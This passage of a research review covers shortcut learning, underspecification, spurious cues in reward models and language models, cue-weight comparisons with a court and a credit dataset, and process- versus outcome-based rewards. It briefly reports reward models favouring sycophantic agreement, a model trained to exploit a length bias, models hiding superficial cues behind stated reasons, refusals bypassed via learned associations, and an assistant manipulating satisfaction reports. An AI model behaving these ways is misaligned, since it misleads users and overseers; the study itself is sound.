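Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the design with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, were always in the other two corners. A network could therefore classify every picture correctly by shape, location or the number of white pixels. This one easily classified new pictures of the same kind, but it did no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere, so it had learned location.

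An ordinary test can't reveal this because researchers usually set aside a random part of their data for it, so it contains the same coincidences as the training set. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the rate of pneumonia differs between hospitals.

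They warned that larger datasets would not remove such opportunities, and tests on larger models support this warning. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports tests of 15 models that answer questions about pictures, including some of the best at the time, on 124 misleading associations. The models often relied on these associations.

### One hundred runs of one model

Two models can learn different cues from the same data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times on the same task, which was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer.

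On the standard test, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and a typical pair of runs gave the same answer to 93% of the questions. In the training data, a sentence usually follows from another if it uses the same words, so a model can learn to check only for shared words. The researchers used a diagnostic test to look for this shortcut. A model that relies on it will answer that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which is wrong. On questions like this one, the runs scored from 0% to 66%.

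The run that scored 0% answered yes every time, as a model that relies completely on shared words would. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The run that scored 66% must have made some use of word order rather than just guessing, because it, like all the runs, was usually right about similar sentences where the answer was yes. The two runs gave different answers to two thirds of the swapped sentences, although their standard scores didn't distinguish them.

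The difference also appears in the models' weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that sorted the same 100 runs by whether one run's weights could be gradually changed into another's without making the model much worse along the way. The sorting produced essentially the same two groups as the diagnostic test.

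More recent work confirms that this kind of task offers easy shortcuts. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small network scored 89.4% when given both sentences and 61.6% when given only the second. Guessing would score 33.3%. The second sentence alone can't settle whether the first implies it, so the improvement over guessing must come from giveaways in the wording. This doesn't show that the network relied on those giveaways to the same extent when it had both sentences.

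### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training.

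Their simplest example is an epidemic. If each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days, early case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D. An infection with β = .3 and D = 10 grows by 20% a day, and so does one with β = .7 and D = 2. A model therefore fits the early cases equally well with either pair of values. But in the standard equations, the first infection peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 5%.

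The same thing happens with redundant cues in real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear formulas that predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so geneticists group them into clusters and use one variant from each. Each formula used a different selection of variants. The formulas were about equally accurate for British participants, but their accuracy varied far more for everyone else. A formula's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other (a correlation of .135), so choosing the most accurate formula for British participants would hardly have improved accuracy for the rest.

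They found similar variation in larger systems. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of .1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Among 100 BERT models used to identify whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The correlation between the models' predictions and the share of women in each occupation ranged from .26 to .51, and this correlation was almost unrelated to accuracy.

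When a procedure is underspecified, a model that uses the right cues scores as well as one that doesn't, so requiring the right cues should not lower accuracy. In other cases, accuracy and the right process conflict directly. Dermatologists sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous. These marks contain information from the doctor's examination, so a network trained on photographs of the lesions becomes less accurate on similar photographs if it is prevented from using the ink.

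A hospital system that predicts kidney injury seems to be a case of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant. Accuracy fell by different amounts across versions, so some had relied more than others on when and how staff ordered tests. After these changes, two versions that differed only in their random starting point mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different moments. A version trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test data.

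### Which of two redundant cues a network learns

As long as redundant cues agree, a network can be accurate using any of them, so its accuracy doesn't reveal which one it learned, as happened with Hall and Novak. For example, if nearly all the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass, and no other animals do, a network that detects grass instead of cows will classify almost all the photographs correctly but fail on a new photograph of a cow on a beach.

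Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of colored, textured shapes in which two of the three properties always predicted the answer. To see which property the networks favored, they measured how well a simple decoder could recover each one from the network's internal activity. The networks favored color over shape, and shape over texture. Untrained networks showed the same order, so decoding the properties from a network before training it could predict which one training would favor. The less favored property was sometimes harder to recover after training than before, even though it predicted the answer perfectly.

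Networks may even rely more on an easy cue than on a more reliable hard one. In another experiment, a network could use a hard cue that matched the answer 90% of the time or an easy one whose reliability varied. A single layer of the network could extract the easy cue, while the hard one required combining inputs nonlinearly. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the answer only 80% of the time. These networks were small and trained on only 256 examples, so the 80% figure shouldn't be taken as typical.

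Hermann and Lampinen could recover the easy cue from a network's activity even when that cue was useless for the task, so finding a cue inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. To find out whether a network used a cue, they had to test the network on cases where the other cue no longer predicted anything.

### More information and worse driving

An imitator's own actions can change the conditions it learned from. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn to drive from recordings of a person. One sees only the road, and the other also sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the second network may learn to brake when the light is on. A network that learned this would never start braking on the road, because the light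 comes on only after it brakes.

Any record of the previous action can cause the same problem. Suppose a driver changes actions once every 20 frames. A policy that repeats the last action predicts the driver correctly 95% of the time, but if it takes over while the car is accelerating, it will keep accelerating indefinitely.

de Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari video games. They trained identical networks on the same expert play, but gave some of them the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. With the extra information, the networks needed many more demonstrations to play as well, or never managed it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the other networks did, and scored fewer points when they played.

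They also report results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game, with and without a record of where the car had just been.

| | Error in predicting the expert | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's history | .83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without it | .99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The network with the history matched the expert more closely on recorded driving but had almost twice as many collisions. Choosing between the two by how well they predicted the expert would have selected the network that drove worse. Compounding errors alone don't explain this, since both networks were exposed to the consequences of their own mistakes.

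The repair has two stages. First, the researchers train one network with a random selection of its inputs blanked out each time, and with an extra input that marks which ones are missing. The network learns a policy for every possible set of causes, including one that does not use the dashboard light. Second, the researchers identify the correct set in one of two ways.

Researchers can let the network drive with different sets of inputs and record only the total reward for each run. Sets that include the misleading input tend to produce lower totals, and a regression on the totals shows which inputs to drop. On the two control tasks, after a few dozen runs the method performed nearly as well as networks trained without the previous action, and the inputs that remained were the true causes. It also matched networks trained that way on two of the Atari games and improved performance on the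 third. An outcome score identified the right process here because the imitator's own actions had broken the link between the cues.

Alternatively, they can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. If a pedestrian steps out while the brake light is off, one answer from the expert shows which of the two explanations of braking is right. This method worked on the control tasks and needed far fewer questions than DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches. It didn't work on the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for scoring points.

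Later methods need less access to the expert or the environment. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the shortcut is the previous action and corrects for it using recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues choose the system's starting state and prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a true cause. They tested it on two simple simulated systems.

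### Two ways to add on a clock

Models with different processes can give the same answer to every question. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add whole numbers on a clock face with 59 hours, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Many of the networks got every answer right but computed the sums in different ways.

Some networks used what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, which places each number at its angle on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the result. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the center. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can check which line is nearest to the midpoint. This works badly for numbers on opposite sides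 of the clock, such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is at the center, where all the lines cross. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

Which algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how much it could use attention, the mechanism by which Transformers combine information from different positions. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants sums, because there are only 3,481 possible questions and a network that answers them all correctly can't fail on a new one. It could matter to someone who wants to shrink the network. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the three main circles, a Clock network still scored 100%, but a Pizza network dropped to 91.4%.

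Clock and Pizza may be the same process. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both follow the same general procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number that best fits all the sets. On this view, the two algorithms are like two programs that use the same method but store their data differently. They can still differ in how the network combines the two numbers being added, while sharing the way it combines the partial results.

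### Shortcuts in language models and reward models

Large language models are harder to study in this way because outsiders seldom know what was in the training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate certain sentence patterns with certain subjects, and that users can exploit this association to get past the models' refusals. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since nobody outside the companies could confirm that those models were trained on the data containing the association. It didn't test models that reason in writing before they answer, so it doesn't show whether such reasoning helps.

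*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to decide when to use tools such as web search. A formatting tag in the prompt usually indicated the type of task. When the tag matched the task in at least 80% of the training examples, agents began to search the web on mathematics problems because the tag was there. At 70% and below, they mostly didn't. The paper leaves open whether other cues would have a similar threshold.

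Shortcuts in reward models are especially important because developers train other models to score well on those reward models. One such shortcut is favoring responses that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that for 30–40% of prompts in which the user is wrong, the average reward was higher for agreeing than for correcting the mistake. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where they had preferred the right answer, but added a user who suggested a wrong one. On school mathematics problems, the models switched to the user's answer between 25% and 87% of the time.

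The data used to test reward models contains shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched a widely used set of preferred and rejected answers. Length and formatting helped predict the label in several parts of the set, and apologetic refusals predicted it almost perfectly in the safety part. A reward model could use these shortcuts to score well, but testing whether a particular model does requires changing the cue while keeping the content the same. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in a plainer style, changing its formatting, length or tone, and checks whether the reward model still prefers it.

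### Training models to use the right cues

If researchers know which cue is misleading, they can penalize a model for using it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = error in the answers + λ × (sensitivity to the forbidden inputs)².

Sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when an input changes slightly, which is close to a cue weight for a single case. The number λ sets how much the reasons count compared with the answers.

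One experiment used pictures of handwritten digits with a gray patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. With a penalty on using the patch, its test score rose to about 96%, matching a network trained on pictures without patches. Training on the process therefore improved accuracy under changed conditions by about 40 points.

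That result depends on knowing where the misleading cue is. It also depends on λ. Researchers usually choose such a number by checking which value works best on held-out data, but here that data contains the same misleading patch. If λ is too large, the model doesn't learn from the answers and does no better than guessing.

When nobody knows the right cue, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalized for using the inputs that earlier ones relied on, and asking an expert to choose among them. On the digits, the second model ignored the patch, but some later ones used it again. An expert would still have to look at each model, because accuracy on ordinary data wouldn't show whether the model used the patch.

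Recent attempts on larger models have had mixed results. In *Spurious Tool Use*, an extra reward for using tools only when the task required them nearly eliminated the agents' reliance on the tag, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. That fits what D'Amour and colleagues expect of underspecified training. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, training on artificial examples helped models resist misleading associations they hadn't seen before but lowered their overall performance. Some of those associations probably carry real information about ordinary pictures, as the ink marks do about skin lesions.

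Reward models have proved hard to correct. *One Bias After Another* located the direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and removed it. One model then deferred to the user less often on one set of questions (16.0%, down from 36.5%), but another deferred more often on the mathematics problems (88.7%, up from 75.6%).

Correcting a model's reliance on one cue can also push it toward another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which a language model trained to exploit a reward model's preference for long answers also became more inclined to agree with users, and vice versa. Longer answers also sometimes score higher because they contain more useful information, so removing every effect of length from the reward would penalize some answers for being thorough.

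## Comparing language models' cue weights with an institution's

A bank or a court that wants a language model to decide cases the way it does usually has a long file of past decisions. Weller and Barkett treated two sets of records as such files and compared the cue weights behind them with those of language models that judged the same cases. They adapted the design from research that compared guidelines for treating depression with what individual doctors prescribed.

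### Ten models and a human rights court

The first study covers 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on whether a state had violated the right to a fair trial. The court found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay, access to counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models then decided the cases from structured profiles, and Weller and Barkett calculated the cosine similarity between each model's cue weights and the court's.

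GPT-5.4-mini's weights were closest to the court's, with a cosine of .84, and those of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 were almost as close. Three more models fell between .59 and .75. The other four ranged from .08 to −.21, with GPT-5.4-nano the lowest. Two unrelated lists of 45 weights would have a cosine more than .15 from zero about a third of the time, so GPT-5.4-nano's weights may well have been unrelated to the court's rather than opposed to them. Neither a model's price nor its general benchmark scores predicted how closely it resembled the court.

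Weller and Barkett then told the models the court's weights, describing each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. Eight of the ten models' weights moved closer to the court's. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −.21 to .70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from −.06 to .63, while the models whose weights already resembled the court's had little room to improve. In a third condition, they showed each model how its own weights differed from the court's and told it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about as much from this as from the descriptions, but Grok 4.1 Fast fell from .84 to .50.

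### What the correlation of .85 can show

Across all models and conditions, similarity to the court correlated .85 with accuracy. This is the study's main evidence that matching the court's process goes with matching its outcomes. The 30 data points aren't independent, because they come from ten models measured three times each. With 30 independent points, the plausible range for the true correlation would be about .71 to .93. With ten, it would be about .47 to .96, which is much wider but still well above zero.

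A bigger limitation is that the study measures "accuracy" only as agreement with the court, on the same rulings that supplied the court's weights. It therefore can't show whether copying the court's process leads to correct decisions. By the lens model equation, agreement has to rise with matching if nothing else changes, just as accuracy did in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled. The correlation could have been low only if the models differed a lot in consistency or in how readily they found violations, or if cosine were a poor stand-in for G. Cosine worked here even though it ignores the correlations among the cues, which is useful to know.

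Even a perfect match in weights would produce only moderate agreement with the court's decisions. The court's fitted weights have an AUC of .714, so they rank a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen non-violation 71% of the time. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a formula with these weights would agree with the court in about two thirds of the cases, compared with half for a coin toss. The court's other reasons lie in cues that nobody coded, or in combinations of cues that a weighted sum can't express.

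GPT-5.4-mini both coded the cues and ranked first, which is a possible problem because its way of reading the cases might suit its own way of deciding them. But Grok 4.1 Fast did almost as well without that advantage, so it can't explain much. A better test of the link would compare each model with itself before and after it learned the court's weights, so that stable differences between models wouldn't affect the result.

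### Five models and a bank's borrowers

The second study uses a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records, each with 20 facts about the borrower. Five of the models classified every borrower as a good or bad risk, and Weller and Barkett scored them on 600 records, half good and half bad. A formula fitted to the records got 71.5% of new ones right, while the models got between 44% and 54% right. The last two columns below follow from the published approval rates and accuracies.

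| Model | Cosine | Share approved | Accuracy | Highest accuracy possible at that approval rate | Share of approved borrowers who were good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | .03 | 5.5% | 52.5% | 55.5% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .06 | 9.2% | 53.5% | 59.2% | 69% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −.04 | 37.5% | 48.8% | 87.5% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −.25 | 50.5% | 44.2% | 99.5% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −.03 | 68.0% | 48.3% | 82.0% | 49% |

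A weighted sum of the cues predicted the models' decisions very well (AUCs of .91 to .94), so each model applied a fairly steady policy, but it had little to do with the fitted one. Telling the models the weights moved all five closer to the fitted policy, but none ended up above .21, and their accuracy stayed near chance.

Similarity and accuracy correlated at .77 across the conditions, but at only .36 without GPT-5.4-nano. Weller and Barkett conclude that the link they found in the court study is unreliable here. Their baseline figures don't support such a sharp contrast. For the five models before they were told anything, the correlation is .95, and leaving out GPT-5.4-nano raises it to .98. Both baseline correlations and the .36 deserve little trust, because each accuracy has a standard error of about two points from chance alone and most of the accuracies lie within five points of each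 other.

Weller and Barkett attribute the contrast to the kind of norm behind each set of decisions. The court follows a settled doctrine that it publishes, so a model can learn it from text, and a reminder helps. The bank's decisions, in their account, mixed real signs of risk with social judgments that anti-discrimination law has since partly overruled. They chose both institutions before looking at the results, and they say that a strong link between similarity and accuracy where the norms are clearly contested would refute their explanation. They also grant that credit risk may just be hard for language models. Several features of the data could explain the contrast more simply.

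### The records show who repaid

The labels in the credit records show how borrowers repaid their loans, not what loan officers decided, so there are no decisions to copy. According to Universität Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a German code book for the data, the label is 1 if the borrower repaid the loan and 0 if the borrower did not repay it properly. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release, likewise defines the label as whether the borrower complied with the contract. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), which summarizes a 2019 report on the data by Grömping, adds that everyone in the file had received a loan, so the bank had approved all 1,000 of them.

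The weights that Weller and Barkett attribute to the bank are the ones that best predict repayment. In the lens model, they belong to the criterion, while the court's weights belong to a judge. The court study therefore tests whether models agree with an institution, and the bank study tests whether they are right about borrowers from 1973 to 1975. (Weller and Barkett misdate these borrowers to the 1990s.) Models could easily do better on one test than the other for reasons unrelated to contested norms.

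The 70% of good borrowers isn't a historical rate either, because whoever drew the sample deliberately included far more bad loans than the bank normally had. Weller and Barkett told Grok 4.1 Fast that it approved too few applicants compared with this 70%, and it then approved 99.5%. They call this a degenerate over-correction, but it is very close to the bank's own approval rate for the same people.

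The code numbers still reflect some of the officers' own views. Universität Hamburg notes that experienced loan officers supplied the points for each category. They gave the most points for property to borrowers who owned a house or land, of whom 56% repaid, and the fewest to borrowers with no known property, of whom 79% repaid. The officers may have been wrong about property, or they may have lent larger sums to owners and turned away all but the safest of the rest. The points are therefore a better basis than the repayment column for comparing a model with this bank's policy.

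### A strict cutoff hides good weights

Cosine similarity leaves out the regression's constant, b₀, which determines how readily a decider approves borrowers and therefore heavily affects accuracy. When half the borrowers are good, a model that approves a share q of all borrowers, where q is at most 50%, must have an accuracy between 50% − q and 50% + q. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5%, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 55.5%, whatever its weights were.

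Assuming roughly normal scores, the best-fitting formula would be only about 55% accurate at DeepSeek-v3.2's approval rate, so the model's 52.5% is less poor than the 71.5% ceiling suggests. Of the 33 borrowers it approved, 24 had repaid. Claude Haiku 4.5's approvals were also clearly better than a random selection. Weller and Barkett remark that models with very different policies had nearly identical accuracy, and for these two models the approval rate largely explains this. Thirty-three approvals are too few to estimate weights for 20 cues, most of which split into several categories, so DeepSeek-v3.2's cosine would probably be close to zero even if its underlying policy had something in common with the formula.

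A measure that ignores the cutoff, such as how often a model ranks a borrower who repaid above one who didn't, would separate poor ranking from a poorly placed cutoff. But the cutoff can't explain GPT-5.4-nano's score. A model that ranks borrowers sensibly scores at least 50% on a balanced set wherever it sets its cutoff. GPT-5.4-nano scored nearly three standard errors below that because it approved borrowers who didn't repay more often than those who did.

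### Labels that mean the opposite

This may be because the most widely used copy of the data has the wrong code table. WU Vienna's *German Credit data* reproduces the description that comes with that copy, and many of the codes in it have meanings quite different from those in the German code book. The shares below come from Universität Hamburg's percentages.

| Code | Meaning in the common copy | Original meaning | Share who repaid |
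|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account, 4 | No checking account | At least 200 marks, or salary paid in for a year | 88% |
| Checking account, 1 | Overdrawn | No checking account | 51% |
| Credit history, 4 | Critical account, or loans elsewhere | Earlier loans at this bank repaid without trouble | 83% |
| Credit history, 1 | All loans at this bank repaid duly | Critical account, or loans elsewhere | 43% |
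| Credit history, 0 | No loans, or all repaid duly | Slow to repay in the past | 38% |

These errors don't affect a regression, which uses the codes and not the words. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* therefore treats them as a problem for interpretation but not for numerical results. But a language model's predictions depend on the words. The better a model has learned how lending works, the more confidently it will reject one of the bank's most reliable customers who is mislabeled as a "critical account." Its weights will then look unrelated or opposed to the fitted ones, and its accuracy may drop below chance.

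Weller and Barkett cite the uncorrected 1994 release. Unless they corrected the labels before showing them to the models, their second study partly measures how the models responded to false information. Some of the wrong labels still fit common sense. The swapped property codes, for example, make owners look like safer borrowers. But the labels for checking accounts and credit history are also wrong, and a careful lender would look at those first. Rerunning the five models on the corrected release would be an easy way to find out how much of the failure remains.

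### Sex, marital status and foreign workers

Weller and Barkett's most interesting claim is that the models adopt the legitimate part of the policy and resist relying on attributes that anti-discrimination law protects. The fitted formula gave sex and marital status a weight of .16 and foreign-worker status .13, while the models gave them .08 and .11 on average. When Weller and Barkett told the models the formula's weights, reliance on the checking account rose from .18 to .35, on loan duration from .06 to .18 and on loan amount from .08 to .16. Reliance on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models, and reliance on sex and marital status hardly changed. However, Weller and Barkett can't rule out that the models are simply bad at adopting arbitrary policies.

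The figures measure how much weight a cue has, not its direction. If a model is told that the checking account is a strong indicator but the labels for that account are wrong, it will rely on the account more and the wrong labels will distort its decisions more. That would explain how the models could adopt the weights for the legitimate cues while their overall similarity stayed near zero. The fall in the weight on foreign-worker status could even be a result of the models following the description they were given. Its weight was lower than those of tenure, property and housing, so a model told it was a weak indicator would have reason to use it less.

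The common copy also mislabels the protected attributes. It reverses foreign-worker status, so over 95% of the borrowers appear to be foreign. In the corrected data, 33 of the 37 foreign workers repaid, compared with 69% of everyone else. A formula that seems to favor Germans in the common copy therefore reflects foreign workers' higher repayment rate. If the bank had been stricter with foreign workers, those who got loans would probably be unusually safe, so this pattern is consistent with discrimination against them, but it rests on 37 people. For sex, the bank used a single code for single men and for women who were married, separated or divorced. The common copy labels everyone with that code as female, although about two thirds were men by Universität Hamburg's percentages.

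Weller and Barkett also compared the importance the models assigned to cues with the weights fitted to their decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, yet the cue's fitted weight was small. Weller and Barkett interpret this as a gap between stated reasons and actual policy. It might be one, but a cue that is the same for 96% of applicants can't explain much of the variation in anyone's decisions. If the model responded to the cue equally strongly in both cases, its standardized weight here would be less than 40% of its weight in a sample where half the applicants were foreign workers.

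Other work does find such gaps when experimenters control the cues. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), language models comparing pairs of texts often changed their verdicts when the prompt contained a superficial cue, such as a text's supposed source or date, without acknowledging the cue.

### What post-training does to the use of cues

A model that gives a valid cue too little weight may not represent the cue internally, or it may represent the cue but fail to use it. Researchers can only infer which is true of a person, but they can inspect a language model's internal states. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) therefore splits the judge's side of the lens into two lenses, one from the cues to the model's internal representation and another from that representation to the answer. Laubrock asks which lens changes during post-training, when developers turn a model that has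 learned to predict text into an assistant.

Laubrock had six small open models, before and after post-training, judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on word frequencies or on the models' internal states could tell the texts apart well. The models' own answers did not separate them well and often ranked them in reverse. On average, post-training made this worse, lowering sensitivity, which measures how well a model ranks the texts regardless of its cutoff, by .34. For a model that started at chance, that drop would reduce the probability of ranking an AI text as more AI-like than a human one from 50% to about 41%.

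Post-training doesn't always hurt. Every model's internal states almost perfectly distinguished true from false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", but several models answered poorly before post-training. After it, their answers used this information. Laubrock traced such changes by copying internal states from one version of a model into another. From the middle layers onward, the states that carried the change were at the question after the text, not at the text itself. In these cases, post-training mainly changed how the model used its information, although in some models it also changed the earlier stage.

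A modest amount of training data can decide which way a model weighs a cue. Laubrock trained one model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a news text. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgments of chat messages reversed. Evidently, the features that suggest AI authorship in news suggest human authorship in chats. A bank that trained a model on its own correct decisions could have the same problem at a branch with different customers.

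The study also shows how much the cutoff matters in larger models. In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked AI-written chat messages above human ones 69–90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Yet it called at most 16% of the AI messages AI-written, so its accuracy would have made it look barely able to tell them apart. Models also react differently to information about how common each answer is. If the share of AI texts stated in the prompt rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge multiplies the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text. The models before post-training adjusted the odds by less than this, and most of the others adjusted them by more. If two institutions with different base rates each told a model their own rate, it could therefore use quite different cutoffs for them, even with the same cue weights.

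*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) finds a similar difference between recognizing a cue and using it. It tested 13 language models on 500 invented scenarios with competing evidence, measuring separately whether each model could identify a cue and whether the cue changed its judgment. Models that recognized the same evidence relied on it to very different degrees, and they used it differently when its presentation changed.

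### The analyst's choice of cues

All these comparisons depend on the choice of cues. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) show how much that choice can matter in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They used a public data set in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities of AI answers, such as factuality and creativity, were to them, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Weights fitted to the ratings showed what people actually rewarded.

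Whether people seemed to follow their own priorities depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. People who said they valued a quality did not reward it more when it was measured by a feature of the answer's text, but they did when it was measured by other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer. An institution's written policy is likely to use similarly broad terms ("sound credit history", "fair hearing"), so an analyst who codes them too literally could find a mismatch where there is none. Features the survey never mentioned, including length, formatting and refusals, were linked to ratings at least as strongly as the text measures of the qualities it did mention.

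Concrete requests were more informative, since people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. But most people had held only about six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights well. Adding personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would choose by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved them by 1.11 points.

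## Training experiments with process-based and outcome-based rewards

A developer who dislikes how a language model reaches its decisions can train it further, but has to choose what to reward. Since 2022, researchers have compared rewards for right answers (outcome-based) with rewards for good steps (process-based). Most used mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can check the steps.

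### How a step-level reward model works

A reward model scores another model's work. To train one that scores only answers, a developer collects many solutions to each problem, has a program mark each solution by its final answer, and trains the reward model to predict the marks, so nobody has to read the solutions. A process reward model scores every step, so somebody has to judge steps first. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labeled steps as positive, negative or neutral (valid but making no progress) and stopped at the first negative one. The reward model then learned to predict the labels.

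To compare solutions, they multiplied the reward model's probabilities that each step was right. Ten steps at .98 each give a score of .82. If one of the ten drops to .30, the score drops to .25, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's rank. Longer solutions also tend to score lower, since thirty steps at .98 give .55.

A developer can use these scores to pick the best of several finished solutions, or as a reward for training the model that writes them. Some newer reward models generate their assessments as text. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three kinds: one outputs only a yes or no on the answer, one outputs a verdict on each step, and one outputs its reasons before each verdict.

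### Answer errors and reasoning errors

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two approaches, on grade-school word problems. The process-based model learned to imitate full human-written solutions. The outcome-based model started from five worked examples, then trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Human raters looked for wrong steps in 200 of each model's solutions that reached the right answer.

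In every row below, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model trained only on answers chose among them.

| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process-based | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-based | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process-based | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
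| On the reward model's scores | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

With voting, the two kinds of training led to nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the outcome-based model made many more wrong steps in reaching right answers. It reached the right answer without a wrong step on about 61% of problems, compared with about 69% for the process-based model. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. If both had to object to a step, the error rates in the first two rows would be 7.9% for the outcome-based model and 4.8% for the process-based model. If one objection was enough, they would be 31.7% and 18.0%.

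One of its solutions correctly worked out that someone who uses 6 face masks a day uses 12 in two days, but explained that there are "2 days in a day", an error that a reward for the right answer can't discourage.

The reward model in the last row was trained without any step labels, yet its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Training on its scores therefore rewarded good steps indirectly. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

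### Picking the best of many solutions

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder problems and far more data, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly had labelers review wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, because those labels would improve it the most. The finished reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

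Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller ones, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers. One small model learned from the large model's labels for each step, and another learned from its overall labels for the same solutions. A third learned from a check of the final answers. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Overall labels worked better than the answer check because they didn't reward right answers reached by bad reasoning.

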